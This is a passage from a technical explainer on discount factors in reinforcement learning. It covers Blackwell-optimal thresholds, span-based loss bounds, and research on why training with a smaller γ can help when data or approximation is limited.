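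The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. If the five-step right loop gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 0.841 to 0.976, although the delay is the same.

### The Blackwell discount factor

Let $\Pi^*_\gamma$ be the set of policies that are discounted-optimal for γ, and $\Pi^*_{\text{bw}}$ the set of Blackwell-optimal policies, which stay discounted-optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest threshold above which the two sets are always the same:

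$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} = \inf\{\gamma \in [0,1) : \Pi^*_{\gamma'} = \Pi^*_{\text{bw}} \text{ for all } \gamma' \in (\gamma, 1)\}.$$

In the two-choice problem with five-step loops, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is 0.841. Someone who knew this value could train with any larger γ, and an exact solution to the discounted problem would also maximise average reward.

Grand-Clément and Petrik, who introduced the Blackwell discount factor, show that the best policy can change several times on the way to this threshold. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once between three options, and nothing happens after the third step:

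| Option | Rewards on steps 1, 2 and 3 | Discounted value | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | $1$ | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ | −2 |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ | 0.89 |

Option A has the highest total reward and is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. An agent with γ = 0.2 picks it, but one with γ = 0.4 picks B, the option with the lowest total, because it gives enough weight to the gain of 6 but too little to the loss of 8. A is optimal again from γ = 0.5 upwards, but C ties with it at exactly 0.75, so an algorithm run at that value could return C. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75 rather than 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

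They also prove that there is no general limit on how many times the best policy can change as γ increases. Suppose one option pays 1 at once and the other pays a fixed series of rewards. The discounted value of the series is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that it crosses 1 at any chosen set of points. So an engineer who gets the same policy from training with γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 can't be sure that a higher γ would also produce it.

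### Why the threshold exists in every finite problem

The existence proof starts from the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, which in matrix form is $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = r_\pi$. This is a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of the states. Cramer's rule gives each value as a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so the value of each state is a rational function of γ.

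The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a rational function. In the two-choice problem, it is

$$V_\gamma^{\text{left}} - V_\gamma^{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}.$$

The difference between two value curves is zero only where its numerator is zero. The numerator is a polynomial, so it has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The two curves therefore either coincide or cross finitely many times between 0 and 1.

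A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many crossings. Above the crossing closest to 1, the ranking of any two policies stays the same in every state, so a policy that is discounted-optimal there remains optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. That crossing is therefore an upper bound on $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$.

The same argument extends to a finite collection of tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to reasoning problems that each end after a limited number of steps. Every problem has a Blackwell discount factor below 1, so the largest of these factors is also below 1, and any γ above it works for the whole collection. This guarantees that a suitable γ exists but does not determine how large it must be.

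The argument can fail when values are not rational functions of γ. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent judges each policy by its worst case within a given uncertainty set. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust problem in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Both actions have the highest average reward in this problem, so switching between them does not reduce the average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the threshold still exists if the uncertainty set has finitely many corner points, for example when each probability can differ from an estimate by at most a fixed amount.

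### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

Grand-Clément and Petrik turned the existence proof into an explicit bound. They write the difference between two values as a polynomial with integer coefficients and show that γ = 1 is always one of its zeros. A 1979 theorem by Rump gives a minimum distance between any two different zeros of such a polynomial. The last crossing below 1 must therefore be at least this far from 1, which yields

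$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1 - \eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},$$

$$N = 2|S| - 1, \qquad L = 2\,|S|\; r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $m$ is a common denominator for all transition probabilities and rewards. $r_\infty$ is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs.

The two-choice problem with five-step loops has nine states, $m = 1$ and $r_\infty = 2$, so the formula gives η ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³². It guarantees the right choice only if γ is within about 10⁻¹³² of 1, although 0.841 is enough. Computers usually store decimal numbers to about 16 digits and would round such a γ to exactly 1. The corresponding horizon is about 10¹³² steps, far longer than any agent could run.

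The bound is so extreme because it covers every problem with the same number of states and the same numerical precision. It depends on precision because tiny differences between rewards can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if the right loop gives a reward of 1.001, the threshold is 0.99975, and it keeps rising as that reward approaches 1. A learning agent also doesn't know $m$, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities.

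The result matters more for computation with a fully known model. Linear programming, a standard way to solve such models, takes time that depends on how many digits γ has, and 132 digits are manageable. So Grand-Clément and Petrik obtained a polynomial-time method that finds Blackwell-optimal policies by solving one discounted problem, without any assumption about how the states are connected.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) tightened the bound in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* and added separate thresholds for the criteria between average-reward and Blackwell optimality. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tightened it further in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients.

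The bound cannot be small for every problem, though. Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructions with random transitions and $n$ states in which the required horizon is on the order of $2^{n/3}$ steps, or about a billion steps for 90 states.

A smaller bound applies when the problem has no randomness and the goal is only the highest average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a horizon of $8Wn^3$ steps is enough if all rewards are whole numbers no larger than $W$ in absolute value. For the two-choice problem, this gives 11,664 steps, far more than the 6 that suffice, but an engineer could still enter the corresponding γ, 0.99991, into a program.

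### Bounding the loss

In practice, a policy with close to the highest average reward is often good enough. When the right loop gives a reward of 1.001, an agent that wrongly goes left loses only 0.0002 per step, so the high threshold of 0.99975 hardly matters. It is more useful to know how much average reward an agent can lose by following a policy that is optimal for a given γ.

There is a short answer if the best attainable average reward, $\bar r^*$, is the same from every starting state. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that attains it and $h^*$ its bias. By the definition of bias, the expected reward in a state under $\pi^*$ equals $\bar r^*$ plus the bias of that state minus the expected bias of the next state. Adding up these rewards with the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ gives

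$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) = \frac{\bar r^*}{1-\gamma} + h^*(s) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h^*(s_t)].$$

The last term is a weighted average of biases, since its weights add up to 1, so it cannot exceed the largest bias. It follows that

$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) \ge \frac{\bar r^*}{1-\gamma} - \text{span}(h^*).$$

Now let $\pi_\gamma$ be a discounted-optimal policy for γ. Its value is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$ in every state, so it satisfies the same inequality. By the stationary-distribution identity, its average reward is $1-\gamma$ times the average of its discounted values over the states it visits. Multiplying the inequality by $1-\gamma$ therefore gives

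$$\bar r(\pi_\gamma) \ge \bar r^* - (1-\gamma)\,\text{span}(h^*).$$

The loss per step is at most the span of the optimal bias divided by the effective horizon. If training stops at a policy whose discounted value is up to δ below the optimum, this bound increases by $(1-\gamma)\delta$.

We can check the bound on the two-choice problem by setting the bias of the central state to 0, which does not affect the span. An agent about to collect the reward of 2 has already taken four steps without reward, so its bias is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. An agent that has just taken the first step of the left loop still has four steps without reward ahead, so its bias is −1.6. The biases of all other states lie between these two values, so the span is 3.2.

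Going left loses 0.2 per step, so the bound rules it out when $3.2(1-\gamma) < 0.2$, or $\gamma > 0.9375$. This is stricter than the true threshold of 0.841 (a horizon of 16 steps instead of 6), but much closer to it than the general bound on $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is.

With loops of 1,000 steps, the span rises only slightly, to about 4, while the loss from going left falls to 0.001 per step. The bound then rules out going left for γ above 0.99975, while the true threshold is 0.9993. At γ = 0.99 the bound allows a loss of 0.04 per step, twenty times the best attainable average reward, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only if the span divided by the horizon is small compared with the average reward.

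An engineer can also use the bound to choose γ from an acceptable loss. Suppose a warehouse in the best stock position is worth $2,000 more over the long run than one in the worst position, and the owner accepts a loss of up to $10 a day. A horizon of 2,000/10 = 200 days is then enough, so γ should be at least 0.995. At the usual 0.99, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most $20 a day.

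### Where the span bound comes from

Wang, Wang and Yang (2022) proved a similar bound in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, to allow average-reward problems to be solved with algorithms for discounted ones. Their bound on the loss is $8(1-\gamma)\,\text{span}(h^*)$, eight times the one derived above. Their result applies to weakly communicating MDPs, in which the agent can travel between any two states, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

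An earlier reduction by Jin and Sidford used the mixing time of the slowest policy, roughly how long the starting state continues to matter. Wang and colleagues questioned why the worst policy should determine how hard it is to find the best one. Both policies in the two-choice problem repeat a fixed cycle, so their mixing time is infinite and the earlier result does not apply to them.

In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2024) trace the underlying approximation of discounted values to a 2020 paper by Wei and colleagues. They keep the same kind of reduction but prove that the number of samples needed to bring the loss down to ε grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, rather than the $1/\varepsilon^3$ in the proof by Wang and colleagues.

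The span is usually unknown, and the data may not be enough to determine it. Zurek and Chen prove that for any number of samples, there are two four-state problems that can't be reliably distinguished with that many samples, even though one has a span of 1 and the other's span can be made arbitrarily large. The span can depend on a rare transition that has not yet appeared in the data.

One alternative is the diameter, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the fastest route. Zurek and Chen say that the diameter can be estimated from data. If no reward is negative, the span is at most the diameter times the best average reward, because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one and lose at most the average reward on each step. In the two-choice problem, the longest such trip takes 8 steps, so the bound is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, which equals the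 span. However, the diameter can be far larger than necessary, for example when a state is hard to reach but barely affects the rewards.

A high γ also requires more computation, even when the model is known. Value iteration, a basic planning method, repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states. In the standard analysis, each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so the number of rounds grows with the horizon. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, found that this estimate can be too pessimistic. Their analysis tracks the span of the error, which ignores any error that is the same in every state, because such an error doesn't affect the choice of action.

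If the optimal policy is unique and settles into a single set of recurring states, this span shrinks faster than the standard analysis predicts, and the rate doesn't fall toward zero as γ approaches 1. Mustafin and colleagues observed this in two small problems with γ between 0.8 and 0.999. The result applies to planning with a known model, so it doesn't remove the difficulties of learning from samples.

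### Choices that the agent cannot undo

The span bound fails if the best attainable average reward depends on the state. Zurek and Chen give a three-state example, which we can picture as a machine. The operator can run it at full power, which earns 1 per step but has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of breaking the machine permanently, or switch it permanently to a safe mode that earns 0.5 per step.

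The safe mode has an average reward of 0.5. Full power has an average reward of 0, because the machine breaks down sooner or later. The span of the optimal bias is 0 in this example, so the span bound would wrongly promise that every γ leads to the best policy. The discounted values are

$$V_\gamma^{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.999\gamma}, \qquad V_\gamma^{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}.$$

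At γ = 0.99, full power is worth 91 and the safe mode 50, so the agent runs the machine at full power until it breaks. It switches to the safe mode only if γ exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The horizon has to cover the time until the damage typically happens, even though the bias does not depend on this time.

Zurek and Chen correct the bound by adding a second quantity, $B$. Under any policy, the agent may pass through states that it will eventually leave forever, and $B$ is the longest expected time it can spend in them. A discounted-optimal policy then loses at most $3(1-\gamma)(B + \text{span}(h^*))$ per step. In the machine example, $B$ is 1,000 steps, and the bound guarantees that a discounted-optimal policy makes the safe choice when γ is above about 0.9998.

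Whether full power is a mistake depends on the evaluation criterion. Over a service life of 1,000 steps, full power earns about 632 on average, compared with 500 for the safe mode. Over 10,000 steps, full power earns about 1,000, compared with 5,000 for the safe mode. The short training horizon is harmful only if the owner wants to keep the machine for longer than about 1,600 steps.

### When the discounted optimum has the lowest total

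Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that the policy with the highest discounted return can have the lowest total return (the plain sum of rewards), and that raising γ does not always help.

Their example has two states, A and B, and an exit. In A, the agent can wait or move to B, and either action gives a reward of −1. In B, it can leave through the exit, which also gives a reward of −1, or go back to A, which gives a reward of γ.

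| Plan, starting in A | Discounted return | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B and leave | $-1-\gamma$ | −2 |
| Go back and forth between A and B | −1 | −∞ |
| Wait in A | $-1/(1-\gamma)$ | −∞ |

Going back and forth has the highest discounted return for every γ between 0 and 1. But each round trip subtracts 1 from the total reward and adds only γ, so the undiscounted loss grows without limit.

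This is consistent with every finite MDP having a Blackwell discount factor, because the reward for returning to A is itself γ, so raising the training discount factor also changes the task. If the reward is fixed at 0.9, the agent goes back and forth when γ is below about 0.966 and leaves when γ is higher. A training factor of 0.95 would still be harmful, since going back and forth loses 50 points over 1,000 steps, while leaving loses 2. But for any fixed reward below 1, a high enough γ leads the agent to leave.

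Yin and colleagues also derive a general bound on the gap in total return between the policy that training produces and the best policy. Two of its three terms are zero if the agent learns the discounted values perfectly. The third is proportional to $L_{\max}(1-\gamma)M$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a run and $M$ is the largest value the estimates may take. Better training doesn't reduce this term. Raising γ may not reduce it much either, because $M$ can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

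If the agent can cycle through the same states forever, $L_{\max}$ is infinite and so is the bound. An infinite upper bound only means that the proof gives no guarantee, though Yin and colleagues take it as a sign that raising γ can be ineffective in such environments. The two-choice problem consists entirely of cycles, yet any γ above 0.841 gives the highest reward per step.

In some tasks, discounting cannot change the ranking. Yin and colleagues prove this for tasks without randomness that give the same positive reward on every step until they end, provided the final state's value is set low enough. The usual value of 0 is low enough. For example, in a pole-balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, a longer run has both a higher total reward and a higher discounted return.

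This agreement can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always balances the pole for 400 steps, while another drops it after one step half the time and otherwise lasts 1,000 steps. The second has the higher expected total, 500.5 against 400. But at γ = 0.99 its expected discounted return is only 50.5, against 98.2 for the first, because the steps that make it better lie mostly beyond the training horizon.

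## Why agents are trained with a smaller discount factor

A smaller γ shortens the training horizon. This can improve the agent's score on the undiscounted criterion, because real agents learn from limited data and store what they learn approximately, and both limitations cause larger errors when the horizon is long. But a smaller γ also makes the training objective a worse match for that criterion, so the agent can learn the wrong policy even if it solves the discounted problem exactly.

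### How limited data mislead a far-sighted agent

Suppose a warehouse can buy from supplier A or supplier B, and A is $10 cheaper per order. Both deliver late 5 per cent of the time, but the agent doesn't know this. In its records of 20 orders from each supplier, A delivered two late and B none. After a late delivery, the warehouse loses $30 a day in sales for the next ten days.

The agent estimates from these records that A is late 10 per cent of the time and B never is. At γ = 0.99, the lost sales after a late delivery count as $284, so A's apparent unreliability costs $28 per order, which outweighs the $10 saving, and the agent picks B. At γ = 0.5, the lost sales count as only $30, or $3 per order, and the agent correctly picks A. The smaller γ helps because it gives less weight to consequences that the agent has estimated badly. If the records were accurate, the agent would still pick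 A at γ = 0.5 and would lose $20 per order.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the effect as overfitting, or fitting accidental features of the data. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from data and computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. It plans with γ, but its score is the policy's value in the true MDP under a higher factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between that value and the best value attainable under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

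A standard remedy for overfitting is to choose from a smaller set of candidates, for example straight lines instead of complicated curves. Jiang and colleagues prove that lowering γ similarly narrows the set of candidate policies. They keep the states, actions and rewards fixed, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and count the policies in $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of those probabilities.

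With the rewards fixed, consider the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, this set contains only the policy that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties), so errors in the estimated transitions cannot change the agent's policy. The set never shrinks as γ increases. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

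The proof that the set never shrinks works by slowing the environment down. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in some environment, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slower version where, on each step, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.909 and otherwise moves as before. A move then takes 11 steps on average. Every policy's value at γ = 0.99 in the slower version is exactly ten times its value at γ = 0.9 in the original, so the policies rank the same. For any two factors γ < γ′, the required probability of staying is $(1-\gamma/\gamma')/(1-\gamma)$.

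### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang and colleagues turn this count into a bound on the planning loss. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards, that these lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the data contain $n$ samples of the next state for every pair of state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

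The first term bounds the loss from planning with too short a horizon. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but more data does not reduce it.

The second term bounds the loss from errors in the estimated model, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. It rises with γ because more policies can look optimal, which increases the logarithm, and because errors in the transition probabilities have larger effects on long-run values, which produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With little data, the second term dominates and a small γ minimises the bound. As the data accumulate, the minimising γ rises towards $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

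The bound supports training with a smaller discount factor, but it is too loose to help choose the value. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so the first term is $90R_{\max}$. No policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$, so even with unlimited data the bound would rule out only losses between $90R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$.

With limited data, the bound is weaker still. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95 per cent confidence, counting all 1,024 policies, the bound at γ = 0.9 falls below $100R_{\max}$ only with more than 2,700 samples for each of the 20 state-action pairs. At about 10,900 samples per pair, 0.9 becomes the value of γ that minimises the bound, which then guarantees a loss of at most $95R_{\max}$.

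For a continuing task, the loss per step is more relevant. Multiplying the bound by $1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ converts it to that scale. The first term then becomes

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,R_{\max},$$

which is $0.9R_{\max}$ in the example. As $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ approaches 1, the second term vanishes but this one approaches $R_{\max}$, whatever γ is. A loss of $R_{\max}$ per step is the most that any policy can lose, so the bound is vacuous for average reward. The span bound for a known model avoids this problem because it depends on how much the states differ in value, not on the largest possible reward.

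### What happened in random problems

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and the mean rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. They set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99. For each MDP, they created 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions). They planned with γ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and 0.99, and noted which value had the lowest loss in the true MDP.

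The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two to three steps. The best γ also rose with the amount of data in almost every one of the 1,000 MDPs.

These low averages are not a reason to use a low γ in other tasks. When several values of γ tied for the lowest loss, Jiang and colleagues picked one at random, which lowers the average even when 0.99 was among them. Also, because transitions are random, the state after a few steps depends little on earlier decisions, so a short horizon misses little. In the two-choice problem, decisions do have later consequences, and a horizon of two to three steps would halve the reward.

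Across 10,000 random problems, no fixed value of γ was best for all dataset sizes. The loss was relatively large for γ = 0.99 when there were few trajectories and for γ = 0.3 when there were many.

Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ. They split the data into three parts, computed a policy for each γ from two of them, and scored it with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ in a model estimated from the third. They repeated this for each part and picked the γ with the highest average score. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every dataset size. However, they warn that a model estimated from a small part of the data can look less random than the true environment, so a myopic policy may score too well.

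The same trade-off appears when the agent has an exact model but too little time to use it. UCT is a planning algorithm that simulates many futures from the current state before it chooses an action. Jiang and colleagues ran it with planning depths of up to 20 steps on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000 simulations per decision, an intermediate depth earned the most reward. The best depth increased with 20,000 simulations and again with 100,000.

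### Noise in observed rewards

Many agents learn values directly from observed rewards, without estimating transition probabilities, and a longer horizon makes their estimates noisier. Suppose a warehouse's daily profit varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars. A discounted sum of profits then has a standard deviation of $500/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ dollars, which grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If two possible orders differ by 200 dollars in total profit and the difference shows up within a few days, then once $\gamma$ is large enough to cover those days, raising it further mostly adds noise.

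| γ | Standard deviation of one observed return | Runs per order needed to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,147 | 263 |
| 0.99 | $3,544 | 2,513 |
| 0.999 | $11,183 | 25,013 |

The last column shows the number of runs needed to bring the standard error of the comparison down to $100, half the true difference. All three values of γ capture most of the $200. The longer horizons mainly add fluctuations in later profits unrelated to the order, and the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. If the difference took a year to appear, the agent would need a long horizon despite this noise.

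### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation means restraining an algorithm so that it follows limited data less closely, often by penalising large estimates or large parameters. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a smaller γ is equivalent to such a penalty in temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The simplest member estimates the value of a fixed policy and changes $V(s)$ after each step by $\alpha[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$. Simple algebra turns this change into

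$$\alpha\,\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right].$$

The first three terms in the brackets form an ordinary update with the higher factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, except that the reward is slightly larger. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty on $V(s)^2$ would.

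With γ = 0.9, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, a reward of 1, and a current estimate of 20 for both states, the ordinary update gives 1 + 18 − 20 = −1. In the second form, the reward is 1.1 and the pull towards zero is 2, so the brackets contain 1.1 + 19.8 − 20 − 2 = −1.1. Multiplying by 0.9/0.99 gives −1 again.

This identity describes what a smaller γ does, but not whether it helps. Amit and colleagues tested that on 1,000 random grid worlds with 16 cells each. With small datasets, a γ below 0.99 gave more accurate estimates of the values at $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, helped about as much.

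The benefit of a lower γ was larger when the data covered all states evenly, because the pull towards zero acts only on states that appear in the data. The benefit was also larger when the starting state influenced the process for a long time, because a few trajectories then represent the whole environment poorly. But a short horizon also tends to do more harm when the effects of early states and actions last. Amit and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that a lower γ distorts average reward less in processes where the starting state's influence fades quickly.

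Amit and colleagues also trained MuJoCo robots with TD3 on at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored the final policies by undiscounted return. They ran each setting 20 times. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 for the four-legged Ant.

L2 regularisation with γ = 0.999 improved the return more than a smaller γ did in some of these tasks, and less in others. So an engineer with little data can sometimes use L2 regularisation instead of shortening the horizon. Amit and colleagues recommend searching over values of γ for each environment and amount of data.

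### Fixed datasets and hidden information

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent is especially likely to have too little data. It learns from a fixed dataset, such as a company's past records, and cannot try out its policy to discover mistakes. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study offline problems where part of the environment is outside the agent's control. They call these outside factors inputs. For example, a hospital allocating beds in a pandemic cannot influence how many patients arrive, and a warehouse cannot control customer demand.

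In their analysis, the agent knows everything except how the inputs change over time, which it has to estimate. The part of their loss bound that comes from errors in this estimate is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\varepsilon\,D_\gamma,$$

where ε is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next input, and $D_\gamma$ measures how much a different input can change rewards and later states. The first factor is 0 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A warehouse with a poor demand forecast thus has more reason to plan over a short horizon than one with a good forecast. As in the bound by Jiang and colleagues, a separate term for the lost future rewards pulls the other way.

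The quality of a forecast may vary, for example between ordinary weeks and holidays, so Lefebvre and Durand suggest a different γ for each input. They prove that similar inputs have similar best values if the loss is a strongly convex function of γ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. That condition can't hold exactly in a finite problem, where γ affects the loss only through the agent's choice among finitely many policies. The loss stays constant until the choice changes and then jumps, so the result is better read as a rule of thumb.

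An agent may also lack information about the present state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states, and it reached 0 when there was only one.

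This is partly because states are merged on the assumption that every state behind an observation is equally likely, whatever policy the agent follows. For a warehouse agent that cannot see its stock, this assumption would make never ordering look best, because orders could not make empty shelves any less likely. In reality they can, so the agent needs a long horizon to learn that ordering regularly is better. The finding therefore applies to problems where the agent's policy has little effect on how likely each hidden state is.

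Lefebvre and Durand also used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a cart, with different levels of random noise in the sensor readings. They tested five values of γ from 0 to 0.98, with ten agents for each combination of γ and noise level. Without noise, agents with γ = 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a lower γ could do better, and with strong noise no agent learned the task. This experiment does not assume that states are equally likely, but it covers only one simple task.

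### Large values that hide small differences

Expanding discounted value into average reward and bias suggests a numerical reason for a smaller γ. The average-reward term, $\bar r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, grows with the horizon, but it is the same in every state, so it cannot help the agent choose an action.

Suppose the warehouse earns $1,000 a day on average, and a good order today again earns $200 more than a poor one, with most of that difference coming within a few days.

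| γ | Common part of the value | Difference between the orders | Size of a 1 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10,000 | about $200 | $100 |
| 0.99 | $100,000 | about $200 | $1,000 |
| 0.999 | $1,000,000 | about $200 | $10,000 |

At γ = 0.9, a network whose estimates are off by 1 per cent can usually still rank the two orders correctly. At γ = 0.999, the same relative error is fifty times the difference between their values, so the agent's choice depends mostly on the error. Overestimating every value by $10,000 would not affect the ranking. But, as Wan and colleagues point out, the network has to approximate the part common to all values separately for each state, so the errors differ between states.

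Even when value estimates are stored in a table, their errors can be uneven because the agent updates some states more often than others. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 and all estimates start at 0. Value iteration then takes about 460 rounds to get within 1 per cent of the correct value at γ = 0.99, and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. The estimate for a state that the agent rarely visits rises more slowly, so that state looks worse than the others although it is equally good.

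Errors also build up because each estimate is based on the next one. If function approximation adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every update, the final error can reach 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. According to Amit and colleagues, Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer had already found that a lower γ can be advisable when the approximation error is large. Jiang and colleagues describe Petrik and Scherrer's work as the first to show that a short horizon can reduce the loss from an inaccurate model. Their own paper deals with errors from limited data rather than from approximation.

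### Raising the discount factor in 15 continuing tasks

Wan and colleagues ran the most extensive test in continuing tasks, comparing γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.999 in 15 MuJoCo tasks. Five of the tasks never reset the robot, five reset it when it falls or flips, and five let the agent choose when to reset. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on every task, with ten runs of 3 million steps per setting, and again scored agents by their reward per step at the end of training.

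The table shows how the higher γ changed the agent's advantage over random actions in the five tasks with automatic resets and in Swimmer, which has none. A change of −50 per cent means the agent lost half of this advantage, and −100 per cent means it did no better than random.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −12% | +1% | −9% | −17% |
| Ant | −14% | −16% | −9% | −34% |
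| Hopper | −8% | −9% | −8% | −29% |
| Humanoid | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| Walker2d | −14% | −4% | −16% | −37% |
| Swimmer | −89% | +709% | +685% | +68% |

Performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. Many of the changes were small, such as losses of less than 1 per cent on an arm-reaching task, and ten runs are too few to distinguish changes that small from chance. The losses on Humanoid were much larger and occurred with all four algorithms.

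TD3 and SAC improved greatly on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but from a very low starting point. Even with the better of the two discount factors, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable Swimmer policy in most runs, partly because the robot's angle readings could grow without limit and the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. When Wan and colleagues converted the angles to a fixed range, the performance of DDPG, TD3 and SAC rose by 347 to 1,608 per cent. The format of the inputs therefore mattered about as much as the choice of γ.

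Raising γ changes both the training objective and the size of the values, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues separated them by keeping the objective the same and adding 100 to every reward. In a continuing task, this raises every policy's average reward by 100 and leaves all biases unchanged, so the policies keep their order at any fixed γ. The only change is that every discounted value rises by $100/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

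Adding 100 to every reward lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations, even after the extra 100 was subtracted from the score. In 13 of them, the agent did worse than random. On HalfCheetah with automatic resets, the four algorithms lost between 55 and 96 per cent of their advantage. Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects. Large common values can therefore ruin learning even when the horizon and the best policy stay the same.

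However, the final size of the common part does not fully explain how much of its advantage SAC loses. SAC earns about 13 per step on HalfCheetah, so the common part is about 1,300 at γ = 0.99. It rises to about 13,000 with γ = 0.999 and to about 11,300 with the added reward. Although these sizes are similar, SAC lost only 9 per cent of its advantage with γ = 0.999 and 55 per cent with the added reward.

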